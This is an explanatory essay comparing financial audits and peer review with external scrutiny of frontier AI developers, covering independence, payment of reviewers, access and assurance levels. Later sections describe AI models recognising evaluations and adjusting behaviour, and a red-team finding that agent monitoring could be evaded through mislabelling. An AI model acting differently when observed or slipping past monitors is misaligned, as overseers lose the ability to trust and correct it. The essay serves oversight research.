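# Financial Audit and Peer Review as Models for External Scrutiny of Frontier AI Developers

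## The 2023 proposal and the practices it draws on

External scrutiny of AI is the examination of an AI system, or of the company that builds it, by people the company does not employ. It includes audits, evaluations (tests of what a system can do and tends to do), red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail or behave harmfully) and independent research. Most of the debate concerns frontier AI developers, the companies whose general-purpose systems are at or near the state of the art. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets the cut-off at one year behind the state of the art.

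Other fields have long had outside checks. US-listed companies have had to publish audited accounts for more than ninety years, according to the PCAOB's *Investor Bulletin* (2025), and scientific journals routinely ask specialists to assess a manuscript before accepting it. Markus Anderljung and nine co-authors, most of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, proposed six requirements for making such checks work on large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) lists them under the acronym ASPIRE: Access, Searching attitude, Proportionality to the risks, Independence, Resources and Expertise.

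### An information problem

Users have to decide which AI systems to rely on, campaigners what to press for, and legislators what to regulate, but developers hold most of the information these groups need. Anderljung and colleagues therefore treat AI governance as partly an information problem. They write that reliable information is "close to a necessary condition" for good governance, though far from sufficient. They want outsiders to know what a model can do, whether it reliably behaves as its users and developers intend, and what effects it has on the world.

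Publishing more information would help, up to a point. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says it wants to answer publicly for its decisions but cannot release everything that bears on safety, because some of the information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Brundage and colleagues add that much of the detail takes an expert to interpret. Someone outside the company therefore needs access to examine the information directly.

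Anderljung and colleagues give outsiders two jobs. The first is to verify what developers claim. For about fifty years, tobacco companies hid data showing that their products were harmful, and AI developers will face similar temptations when they describe the risks of their own products. The second is to find what developers have missed. A company may prefer not to look too hard, and even an honest one is unlikely to find every important flaw, because a language model can behave in a vast number of ways and its inner workings are hard to understand. Outsiders bring different expertise and motives to the search.

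### What auditors and referees do

A financial audit covers the first of those jobs well and the second only partly. The company's management prepares the financial statements and takes responsibility for them, and an outside accounting firm examines them. *Financial Assurance* (2024), from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, describes audits as reviews of management's certified claims. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private body, writes the accounting rules. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002, sets the rules for auditing and inspects and disciplines the firms that audit listed companies.

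The auditor first works out where serious errors are most likely and spends more time there. Checking every transaction is seldom worth the cost, so auditors test samples, and the PCAOB's *AS 2315* explains how to draw conclusions from them. If an auditor checks every twentieth item in a set of 1,000 and finds that those fifty items overstate the true figures by a total of $3,000, the projected error for the whole set is twenty times that, or $60,000. The auditor compares the projected error with the "tolerable misstatement", the most error the account could contain without making the financial statements seriously wrong. On a $1 million account with a tolerable misstatement of $50,000, a projected error of $10,000 is reasonably comfortable, but one close to $50,000 is not, because the sample may have understated the error.

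Auditors also test internal controls, the procedures a company uses to prevent and catch its own errors. They might sample payments and count how many lack the required approval. If they plan to rely heavily on that control, they may accept a failure rate of at most 5 percent.

At the end of the audit, the firm issues a report. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1000*, the auditor either gives an opinion on whether the financial statements, taken as a whole, present the company's position fairly "in all material respects", or states that it cannot give one. In some audits, the auditor also gives an opinion on whether the company's internal controls work.

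Auditors look for material misstatements, whether caused by error or fraud. The UK Financial Reporting Council (FRC) says in *What is an audit?* (2025) that a misstatement is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the economic decisions of people who use the accounts. Auditors promise "reasonable assurance", which is a high level of confidence but not certainty, and the FRC says the remaining risk cannot be quantified. The PCAOB also requires auditors to be sceptical, which means assuming neither that management is honest nor that it is dishonest.

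Auditors who sample a company's recorded entries, however, cannot find the ones that are missing. The PCAOB gives the example of sales that a company never recorded, which an auditor might catch by starting from the shipping documents instead. That works because an auditor knows what records a sale leaves. There is no equivalent list of everything a language model can do, so auditing is a much less suitable model for finding new problems.

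Journal peer review works differently from a financial audit. An author submits a manuscript, and the editor decides whether to send it out for review. If so, the editor picks referees, experts who usually do not work for the journal, and they read the manuscript in confidence, criticise it and recommend a decision. The ICMJE's *Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process*, guidance from an international committee of medical journal editors, leaves the final choice to the editor, who may reject a paper for reasons unrelated to its quality, such as a poor fit with the journal. The process does not produce a signed opinion that the findings are true.

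Referees judge the work mainly from the authors' written account. Editors should give referees all the relevant material. According to the ICMJE, some journals want an independent statistician to analyse a trial's data before they accept the paper, while others only ask the authors to say whether outsiders may see the data.

That makes referees better at spotting weak research than invented research. Gallagher, in *Fraud*, describes a fabricated study in *The Lancet* that claimed common painkillers protect against oral cancer. The journal's editor, Richard Horton, responded that peer review is good at picking up poorly designed studies but is not meant to detect fabrication. The historian Melinda Baldwin agrees in *Fraud and Peer Review* (The Scholarly Kitchen, 2022), saying that a careful referee may notice inconsistencies but nobody should be surprised when fabricated data gets through.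 An auditor who missed a large fraud could not offer that defence so easily, because looking out for fraud is part of an auditor's job.

### The six requirements

Anderljung and colleagues introduce their framework with the example of Enron, the US energy company whose auditors failed to uncover and report a continuing fraud. They attribute this failure to the auditors' lack of independence from management, their incentives not to criticise the company, formulaic auditing standards, and a lack of expertise and resources on the committee that oversaw the auditors. Four of the six ASPIRE requirements (searching attitude, independence, resources and expertise) correspond almost one for one to these causes, while access and proportionality have other origins.

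Access is on the list because outsiders need the model to evaluate it, along with background on how the developer built it and how people use it. Sometimes they need more than the public product, such as a version without its safety training. But wider access makes it more likely that the model will leak, which nobody can undo, or that knowledge of how to build a similar one will spread. One compromise in the proposal is "structured access", in which outsiders work with the model through a controlled cloud service and never hold a copy.

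Searching attitude is the least familiar of the six. Benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions or tasks, make it easy to compare models, but Anderljung and colleagues consider them informative but insufficient. Benchmarks go out of date quickly, and in 2023 none existed for some serious risks. Developers can also game them, much as Volkswagen built cars that met emissions limits only during official tests. Anderljung and colleagues therefore want reviewers to have an incentive to find problems, and legal protection against retaliation when they search in good faith. Reviewers should try to "break" a model by drawing out unwanted behaviour, and to "stretch" it by finding the upper limit of what it can do, including abilities nobody thought to test for.

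Proportionality means that riskier models get more scrutiny. In aviation, a change to an existing aircraft faces a lighter certification process than a new design. Under the 2023 proposal, scrutiny of an AI model would depend on how capable and novel it is, how prone it is to accidents and misuse, where people will use it, and how many people it will affect. This is somewhat circular, because regulators would have to decide how closely to examine a model before anyone has measured what it can do. The proposed solution is to predict its capabilities from those of earlier models, then adjust the scrutiny as results come in. That is sensible enough, though it will work worst for a model that differs sharply from its predecessors, which is the kind of greatest concern in the proposal.

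Under independence, a developer has to give up some control over four decisions:

- Who selects and pays the reviewers, because a developer that controls this can press them for friendly treatment.
- What questions they ask and what methods they use, because a developer could otherwise mark important questions as off-limits.
- What access they get, because whoever grants access holds a veto over the whole exercise.
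- What happens to the results, because findings are of little use if the developer can stop reviewers from telling the people who need to know.

The argument comes from Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, who compared thirteen audit schemes in fields such as finance, environmental protection and health care. They concluded that an outside audit may be no different in practice from a company auditing itself if the company picks and pays the auditor, sets the scope and the access, and faces little follow-up. Even financial auditing, the most established model, falls short on one of the four decisions, because in the scheme for US-listed companies that Raji and colleagues describe, the audited company chooses and pays its auditor.

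The resources reviewers need are time, money and computing power. As a warning about time, the proposal cites the Boeing 737 MAX, tracing its two crashes in part to a rushed certification process. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when the proposal was written, had six months of evaluation before release, whereas new drugs and aircraft designs can have several years. Pay has to be good enough to attract leading specialists, and developers should make sure reviewers have enough computing power, for example by giving them free use of the model.

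A general-purpose model raises questions in too many fields for any single team to answer, so the 2023 proposal calls for reviewers from different disciplines, institutions and cultures. Some of these questions also require deep expertise. Perhaps only a few people in government know enough to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and they are hard to hire.

### When scrutiny applies, and what governments should do

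Anderljung and colleagues want outsiders involved at three stages. During development, reviewers could study smaller models or the training data to predict what a new system will be capable of, and the results would inform decisions about whether to train it and how tightly to guard it against theft. They could also check whether the developer is keeping its public safety commitments. Before deployment, they would act as malicious users, stress-test the safeguards and help decide whether and how to release the model. After deployment, they would keep monitoring the model, because users often discover abilities that earlier testing missed, for example by connecting it to other software. In response to their findings, a developer might strengthen the safeguards, restrict access or withdraw the model.

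For some years, external scrutiny mostly covered only the end of the middle stage. Apollo Research, a lab that tests models for dangerous behaviour, says in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that until recently outsiders often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before public release. It argues that some of the worst risks can arise long before that, while a company is using the model internally. Developers have begun to expand access. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the agreements but judged that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,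 had promised in September.

The policy recommendations in the 2023 paper follow the six requirements. Anderljung and colleagues ask policymakers to:

- mandate secure access for qualified reviewers, with some form of accreditation or vetting to decide who qualifies;
- create legal safe harbours for good-faith testing, and set several independent teams to work on the same model, ideally with rewards for those that expose flaws;
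- write standards that name the objectives of an evaluation and leave the methods open;
- sort models into risk classes, on the pattern of the biosafety levels that laboratories use;
- define what independence requires, promote standard contracts, stop companies from imposing unreasonable non-disclosure agreements, and hold the reviewers themselves to account;
- fund training for evaluators outside the companies, and supply government experts where national security is at stake.

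The proposal's most concrete recommendation is that the frontier models of the day get at least six months of external scrutiny or red-teaming before deployment, with longer periods for riskier models. The only AI precedent it cites for a testing period is GPT-4, so the proposed minimum is about what one company had already done voluntarily for one model. This precedent suggests that developers could manage six months of testing in 2023, but it does not show how long reviewers need to find the faults that matter.

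### What the authors borrow, and what they concede

Anderljung and colleagues cite many other industries but write very little about any of them. Their main example of failed scrutiny, Enron, takes up two sentences. They use tobacco to illustrate false claims, Volkswagen to illustrate gaming a test, and the 737 MAX to illustrate haste. Aircraft certification and biosafety levels both illustrate proportionality. They do not explain how auditors draw samples, decide what is material or word an opinion, so anyone who wants to apply financial auditing to AI has to get those details from other sources.

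The 2023 proposal remarks that outside reviewers "might be better understood as scientists rather than auditors", because their task is to extend understanding and not to measure a system against best practice. The comparison is with how scientists investigate things. The proposal does not discuss journal peer review, and a referee who read a developer's report without examining the model itself would not meet its requirement for a searching attitude.

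Some of the same people, including Anderljung, later returned to the word "audit" in *Frontier AI Auditing*. In that paper, Brundage and colleagues define the activity as verifying developers' safety and security claims and evaluating their systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep access to non-public information. This is much closer to the accountant's job and, as they acknowledge, depends on good standards to audit against. They keep the searching attitude by insisting that auditors set their own criteria and do more than validate the tests a company has chosen.

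Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge limits to their proposal. They leave the detailed decisions to others, and say they favoured advice that seems clearly good in many situations over advice that is specific. They write that even well-designed scrutiny is unlikely to find every important risk, and that a clean result may make people feel safer than they should. They insist that developers remain responsible for the safety of their systems, even when others have examined those systems. Scrutiny has an effect only if its findings change important decisions, which may require regulators and the public to have more power over developers than they had in 2023.

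## Choosing and paying the outside reviewer

The 2023 proposal calls for AI developers to give up some control over who reviews them and who pays the reviewers. Financial auditing is an awkward precedent because listed companies choose and pay their own auditors. After Enron showed how badly this arrangement can fail, Congress passed a law that changed only part of it.

### Enron and the reforms that followed

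In 2000 Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and another $27 million for consulting and other work. Enron was using partnerships, some of them run by its chief financial officer, to hide debt and inflate profits. Accounting rules let a company leave such a partnership off its books if outsiders controlled it and had put in at least 3 percent of the capital. Some of Enron's partnerships failed that test. Others were supposed to cover Enron's losses on its investments but held mostly Enron shares, so they became less able to cover those losses as Enron's share price fell.

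Andersen had earned fees for advising on some of these deals, so its auditors were partly checking their own firm's work. When Carl Bass, an accounting specialist at Andersen, objected to Enron's treatment of some transactions, Enron complained and Andersen took him off the account. In November 2001 Enron corrected its accounts, removing nearly $600 million of previously reported profit, and it filed for bankruptcy the next month. Andersen staff had meanwhile shredded Enron documents, and in 2002 a conviction for obstructing justice put the firm out of business. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005.

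The $52 million Enron paid Andersen was well under 1 percent of the firm's worldwide revenue of roughly $9 billion, but it mattered far more to the Houston office and the partner who ran the account. An audit firm with thousands of clients can still go easy on one of them if the people doing the work depend on that client.

The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 bars audit firms from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. It moved responsibility for hiring, paying and overseeing the auditor from executives to an audit committee of independent directors. The partner in charge of an audit must step down from that role after five years. A firm also cannot audit a company whose chief executive or chief financial officer worked on the company's audit for that firm within the past year.

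The Act also set up the PCAOB, which decides which firms may audit listed companies. Listed companies and brokers fund it through a compulsory fee, so a company that dislikes its findings cannot withhold the money. But listed companies still pay their own auditors. Three former heads of the US securities regulator testified in favour of making companies change audit firms periodically (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*), but Congress did not adopt the idea.

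PCAOB inspectors still find many deficient audits. In 39 percent of the audits they reviewed in 2024, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion, down from 46 percent in 2023. The 2024 figure for the four largest firms was 20 percent. Inspectors deliberately pick riskier audits, so the typical audit is probably better. A deficient audit also does not mean that the accounts are wrong. It is unclear from these figures how much the reforms helped, because nobody ran comparable inspections before 2002.

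### A field experiment with pollution auditors

Better evidence on who should choose and pay the reviewer comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, heavily polluting plants there have had to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. On paper, the scheme had strong safeguards. The regulator recertified each audit team every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor caught filing false reports could lose its certificate.

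In practice the reports were close to worthless. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit that would have cost roughly 40,000 to do properly, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300 at the time). The regulator thought the reports were too unreliable to use for enforcement and barely read them.

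Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement on all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly put 233 plants in the new scheme and left 240 in the old one for two years, 2009 and 2010. The new scheme had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
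- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat ones. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Under the old scheme, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and suspiciously many readings fell just below it. *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013) reports that 59 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but standard audits cited only 7 percent. The new scheme cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent.

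Some audit firms worked under both schemes at once, and they reported higher pollution at the plants under the new one. That largely rules out the explanation that the new scheme attracted more honest auditors.

Average emissions from plants in the new scheme also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly through cleaner waste water. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, and the share of plants within the legal limits hardly changed. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme violations, so the dirtiest plants risked the most from an accurate report. In 2015 Gujarat's regulator issued new guidelines that require random assignment of auditors, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

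The experiment tested the four changes as one package, so Duflo and colleagues could not separate their effects. They argue that the changes depend on each other, because repeat checks do little if an auditor still profits from a reputation for leniency, and random assignment does little if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements. There is some weaker, non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped by itself, because reported pollution jumped when this began. The old scheme also lacked serious supervision, which US financial auditing has. The experiment therefore shows that certification and rotation were not enough when plants chose and paid their auditors and nobody checked the results. It does not show whether payment by the client is tolerable under close supervision.

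Some of the package would be hard to copy for frontier AI. In the second year, Gujarat had 34 audit firms that could all take the same standard readings, so it made little difference which one a plant got. AI evaluators specialise, so one that is good at assessing biological risks may know little about testing whether a model deceives its overseers. Random assignment also works partly by making any one client unimportant to the auditor, which is difficult when there are perhaps half a dozen clients in the world. A repeat reading of sulphur dioxide is also easy to interpret, but two competent teams can test the same model and disagree because they used different methods.

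The repeat checks look like the most useful part to borrow. A second team could redo a random fraction of the first team's tests, with the same model and settings, and publish how often the results agreed. That would catch skipped or misreported tests, but not risks that neither team thought to test for.

### Who chooses and pays AI evaluators now

AI developers mostly pick their own reviewers. Brundage and colleagues describe private contracts under which developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment. The public rarely sees the terms. Payment is a smaller problem for some evaluators than for others. METR, the nonprofit that has started work inside Anthropic, is funded by donations and does not accept gifts made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies. In August 2026 METR reported that it had raised commitments of around $71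 million in six months, so at least one evaluator can raise substantial funding without charging the companies it examines.

A developer can withhold access as well as money. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that, for its first Frontier Risk Report, the organisation used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with non-public information about how the companies used them. Donors cannot supply that access. An evaluator whose work depends on being invited back has a reason to be lenient even if the developer does not pay it.

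Evaluators have tried to write rules for how they are chosen and paid. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, published an open letter in September 2026 with more than 100 signatories. The Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) rules out evaluators that AI companies own or govern, evaluators with other significant business with those companies, and any reward that depends on the findings. Evaluators would also keep full editorial control.

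Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, thinks the forum's more detailed standard, AEF-1, has many gaps. He argues that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He imagines an evaluator who used to work at the company, gave his shares to his sister, takes funding from their father's charity, and gets a lucrative job offer from the company during the evaluation. He also argues that AEF-1 cannot deal with the hope of future access. This seems right, and it is hard to see how any disclosure rule could fix the problem, because an evaluator who discloses a wish to be invited back still has that wish.

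Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. The evaluators Anthropic names besides METR are SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture also has a multi-year partnership with Anthropic to bring Claude to business customers. The forum's letter, read plainly, rules out this kind of other business, and combining it with evaluation resembles the mix of auditing and consulting that Sarbanes–Oxley banned. An accounting firm could not have an equivalent arrangement with a listed company it audits, though this does not mean Accenture's work will be poor.

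Stricter rules would shrink an already small pool of reviewers. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) says that few outside organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments, and that assessors design their studies inconsistently for lack of technical standards. The Forum is the developers' own industry body, so it has a reason to stress how hard it is to find suitable reviewers. Still, the people who know most about frontier models have often worked at the companies that build them. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between the companies and audit roles, which would help with independence but make hiring harder.

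### Other ways to pay, and who checks the checker

A levy would address the payment problem most directly. Developers would pay a compulsory fee into a fund, and someone else would use the fund to hire reviewers. The PCAOB funds its own budget this way, but the fees do not pay for audits. Gujarat's central pool is an inexact precedent, because the researchers raised the money for the study rather than collecting it from the plants. A levy would also require legislation. Developers could set up a voluntary pool sooner, but any of them could leave after a bad report.

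Philanthropy already pays for much of METR's work and requires no legislation. But much of the philanthropic money available for AI safety comes from people who made their fortunes in technology, so Bak-Coleman's complaint about donors' stakes matters.

Insurers have more reason to want an accurate assessment, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide which AI risks insurers may exclude from their policies, and to require explicit cover for AI risks when they buy from frontier developers. An insurer would then have a reason to ask for a real audit. But an insurer that owes at most $1 billion loses the same amount in a $1 billion accident as in a far larger one, so it has little reason to pay for research into the worst disasters.

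None of these payers can easily tell a good auditor from a bad one. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with tiered certificates and endorsements for specialisms. Above it they want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. This body would be a nonprofit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and its standards would need final government approval. Several of the paper's co-authors work for organisations that evaluate, certify or insure AI systems, and would gain from a larger audit market. Brundage and colleagues concede that having the client pay is a problem and call for urgent work on alternatives.

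In Gujarat, false reports were common even though auditors were certified and each team had to include people with degrees in environmental engineering, chemical engineering, chemistry and biology. New incentives, including a real chance that someone would repeat their measurements, changed the auditors' behaviour. An overseer for AI audits would need the power and access to redo some of the work, as well as a list of approved firms.

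### Private auditors or government evaluators

The main argument for private auditors is capacity. Brundage and colleagues argue that a market of for-profit and nonprofit auditors would avoid relying on governments alone for the necessary technical expertise, staff and agility. Private firms can pay more than a civil service and grow with demand. Under a PCAOB-style body, the government would supervise the auditors without testing every model itself.

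Government evaluators do not depend on developers for income, and they can hold classified knowledge about weapons. By 2023, Britain had set aside £100 million for a Frontier AI Taskforce, partly so that neutral third parties would assess AI risks. However, a ministry can pressure its evaluators for political reasons, and a government that wants its national AI companies to win may not want bad news about them. Unless a law compels access, a government team also needs the developer's permission, as METR does.

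The arguments favour using both government and private reviewers. Governments are the obvious choice for biological, nuclear and cyber risks, where the relevant knowledge is secret, and private auditors can cover the wider range of company practices. Either kind of reviewer needs a right of access that the developer cannot withdraw when it finds the review unwelcome.

### Who has to hire an auditor

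As of December 2026, developers face a mixture of law, proposals and promises. The firmest rule is Illinois's SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. This removes their choice over whether to be audited, but it does not by itself stop them from shopping for a lenient auditor, as Gujarat's plants did under the same kind of legal duty. Whether the law prevents this will depend largely on how Illinois polices independence before the first audits are due.

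OpenAI backs the proposed federal FRONTIER Act, but a proposal doesn't require anyone to hire an auditor. Under such a law, auditors would also need standards to audit against. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's own blueprint for federal rules, points out that the blueprint's third-party audits rely on methods that do not yet exist. A developer's support is welcome, but it is weak evidence that audits would be independent unless the developer also supports letting someone else choose the auditor and set the fee.

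The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models for the most serious risks, and they find and appoint these evaluators themselves. They may skip outside evaluation for a model similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search early and still cannot find a qualified evaluator. The second exception could matter a good deal while evaluators are so scarce.

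The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September 2026, sets the nearest deadline. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that oversees the other three. The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

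On 3 December the companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December, according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The board committees should aim to meet by the end of January 2027. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Four weeks is also very little time for a company to find an auditor it doesn't already work with.

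Desai (2026) argues in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not define who counts as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. She warns that an audit firm might help design a company's safety controls and then issue a favourable report on them, or agree to a scope so narrow that it misses the main risks. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so the minimum qualifications she wants would probably suit her firm. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another audit company, also calls for rules in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), and his interest is clear from the title. Their criticism is still sound, because under the accord the developer picks the auditor, negotiates the fee and can decline to renew the contract, powers that Anderljung and colleagues wanted it to share.

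The board committee could partly solve this problem without a new law. Under the accord, it will receive the external auditor's reports. If the companies also let independent directors choose the auditor, set its pay and decide whether to dismiss it, they would match what Sarbanes–Oxley requires of listed companies. That would still fall short of the 2023 proposal, because directors work for the company too, but it would take these decisions away from the executives whose products are under review.

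## Giving access and searching for faults

An independent reviewer can still miss a serious fault by testing too little or looking in the wrong place. Financial auditors decide how much to test with a simple formula:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Audit risk is the chance that an auditor approves accounts containing a material misstatement. Inherent risk is the chance that the misstatement arises, control risk is the chance that the company's internal controls miss it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests miss it too. Auditors can lower only detection risk, which they do by testing more.

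Suppose an auditor will accept an audit risk of 5 percent. She assumes the misstatement will arise, so inherent risk is 1, and she trusts the company's controls to catch it half the time, so control risk is 0.5. Detection risk can then be 10 percent, because 1 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. If the misstatement affects 1 percent of items, the chance that n randomly chosen items are all clean is 0.99 to the power n, which drops below 10 percent at 230 items. If she doesn't trust the controls at all, control risk rises to 1, detection risk must fall to 5 percent, and she needs 299 items.

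The same arithmetic gives much bigger numbers for AI. Suppose a chatbot does something dangerous once in a million uses. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing this at least once, a tester needs about 3 million random samples. If the tester trusts the developer's safeguards to work half the time, the number only falls to about 2.3 million. If people use the chatbot a billion times a day, the fault will occur about a thousand times a day. A tester may be able to afford three million short prompts, but probably not three million runs of an AI agent (a model that carries out long tasks by itself, using software tools).

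### Attackers, and systems that recognise a test

Even 3 million clean samples would not show how often attackers could trigger a fault. The calculation assumes that faults turn up in real use as often as in a random sample, but attackers search for the rare prompt that works, then reuse and share it. A fault that ordinary users meet once in a million uses might appear every time for someone who knows that prompt.

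This is a good reason for the "searching attitude" that Anderljung and colleagues wanted. A reviewer who behaves like an attacker can find rare faults far faster than random sampling would, but can no longer calculate a confidence level. If a skilled team spends a month trying to break a model and fails, there is no formula for the chance that a better team would succeed.

The calculation also assumes that a system behaves the same way during a test as it does afterwards. Volkswagen's diesel cars behaved differently because their software detected the conditions of an official laboratory test and turned the emissions controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal limit. Testing more cars in the laboratory would only have made regulators more confident that the cars met the limit. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy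 in 2014 by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. Volkswagen admitted the cheating in September 2015, after US regulators threatened not to approve its 2016 models.

Recent AI models sometimes show signs of detecting that they are being evaluated, and unlike Volkswagen's software, they can do this without being programmed to. Their behaviour can also depend on who seems to be asking. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an experiment in which Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks but varied who appeared to be setting them. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when that person appeared to work for an AI company. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the person, but newer models' reasoning no longer does, which makes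 the problem harder to spot.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. This would be the equivalent of the road test. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that random samples of real use cannot reveal new problems before they happen. He is right, but the samples would still show whether a model's good behaviour in tests carries over to ordinary use, which laboratory testing cannot establish.

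### What reviewers get to see

The conclusions a reviewer can draw also depend on their access. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) describe three levels of access to a model in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, which they wrote for the British defence think tank RUSI with support from Google.

Reviewers with black-box access can send the model prompts and read its outputs. This can show that a dangerous ability exists but not that it is absent, since other prompts might bring it out. They may also misjudge why the model behaved as it did, because they know little about its design.

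Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's inner workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. Reviewers may also be able to fine-tune the model (train it further on their own examples). This helps them find abilities that ordinary prompts leave hidden, so not finding an ability is stronger evidence that the model lacks it.

White-box access covers everything, including the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its internal activity as it runs, and its training data. Hurel and colleagues think this probably allows the most accurate risk assessments. In principle, a reviewer could look for the cause of a behaviour as well as the behaviour itself. But Anderljung and colleagues cautioned in 2023 that methods for evaluating models from the inside were at a very early stage.

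To check whether a company follows its own safety rules, reviewers need access to documents and staff, because even complete access to a model would not reveal this. Chiodo argues that auditors primarily need access to people, and that giving them a million documents has the same effect as giving them none because nobody can get anything done with so many. A pilot at Anthropic in March 2026 supports his view. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes how one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents. The employee found a flaw that could cause the company to mislabel agent activity, making it much less likely that anyone would monitor that activity. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

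Chiodo worries that auditors who work this closely with staff, and go to staff drinks on Fridays, will find it hard to criticise their new friends. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Rotating the auditors inside the company would help, though each newcomer would need time to learn its systems.

Access also creates security risks. An intruder who got in through a reviewer could steal the model, learn enough to rebuild it, tamper with it, or work out how to bypass its safeguards. Reviewers could also leak information by accident, lose their login details, or keep their access after the review ends. Deeper access increases these risks, since a thief who has the weights can run the model without any of the developer's restrictions.

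Security is often a better reason to bring outside reviewers on site than to keep them away, as developers sometimes do. Charnock and colleagues note that remote reviewers need credentials that work over the internet, while visitors can use company devices in a secure room. European Central Bank inspectors already work in lockable offices at the banks they examine, with read-only access to the relevant systems. Visitors overhear more than remote reviewers, so Charnock and colleagues suggest separating them from unrelated work and making them wait before joining a competitor. Technology might eventually let reviewers test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets. Brundage and colleagues cite a trial of this with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute, but it covered only small systems that were not in commercial use.

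### Four levels of assurance

Accountants tell readers how much confidence to place in a review by calling its assurance "limited" or "reasonable". In January 2026, Brundage, Anderljung and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for the same purpose.

| Level | Duration | Access | Main methods | Expected readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to versions of one system, some internal information | Tests for dangerous abilities, limited red-teaming, a few interviews | Already possible |
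| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems, safety documents, decision records, staff in several departments | Repeats of some company tests, extensive red-teaming, checks that the tested model is the one in use | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, authority to examine anything | Continuous monitoring, review of major decisions as they happen | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
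| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Full access for several independent teams, including short-notice inspections | Hardware checks and other tests designed to expose deliberate deception | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

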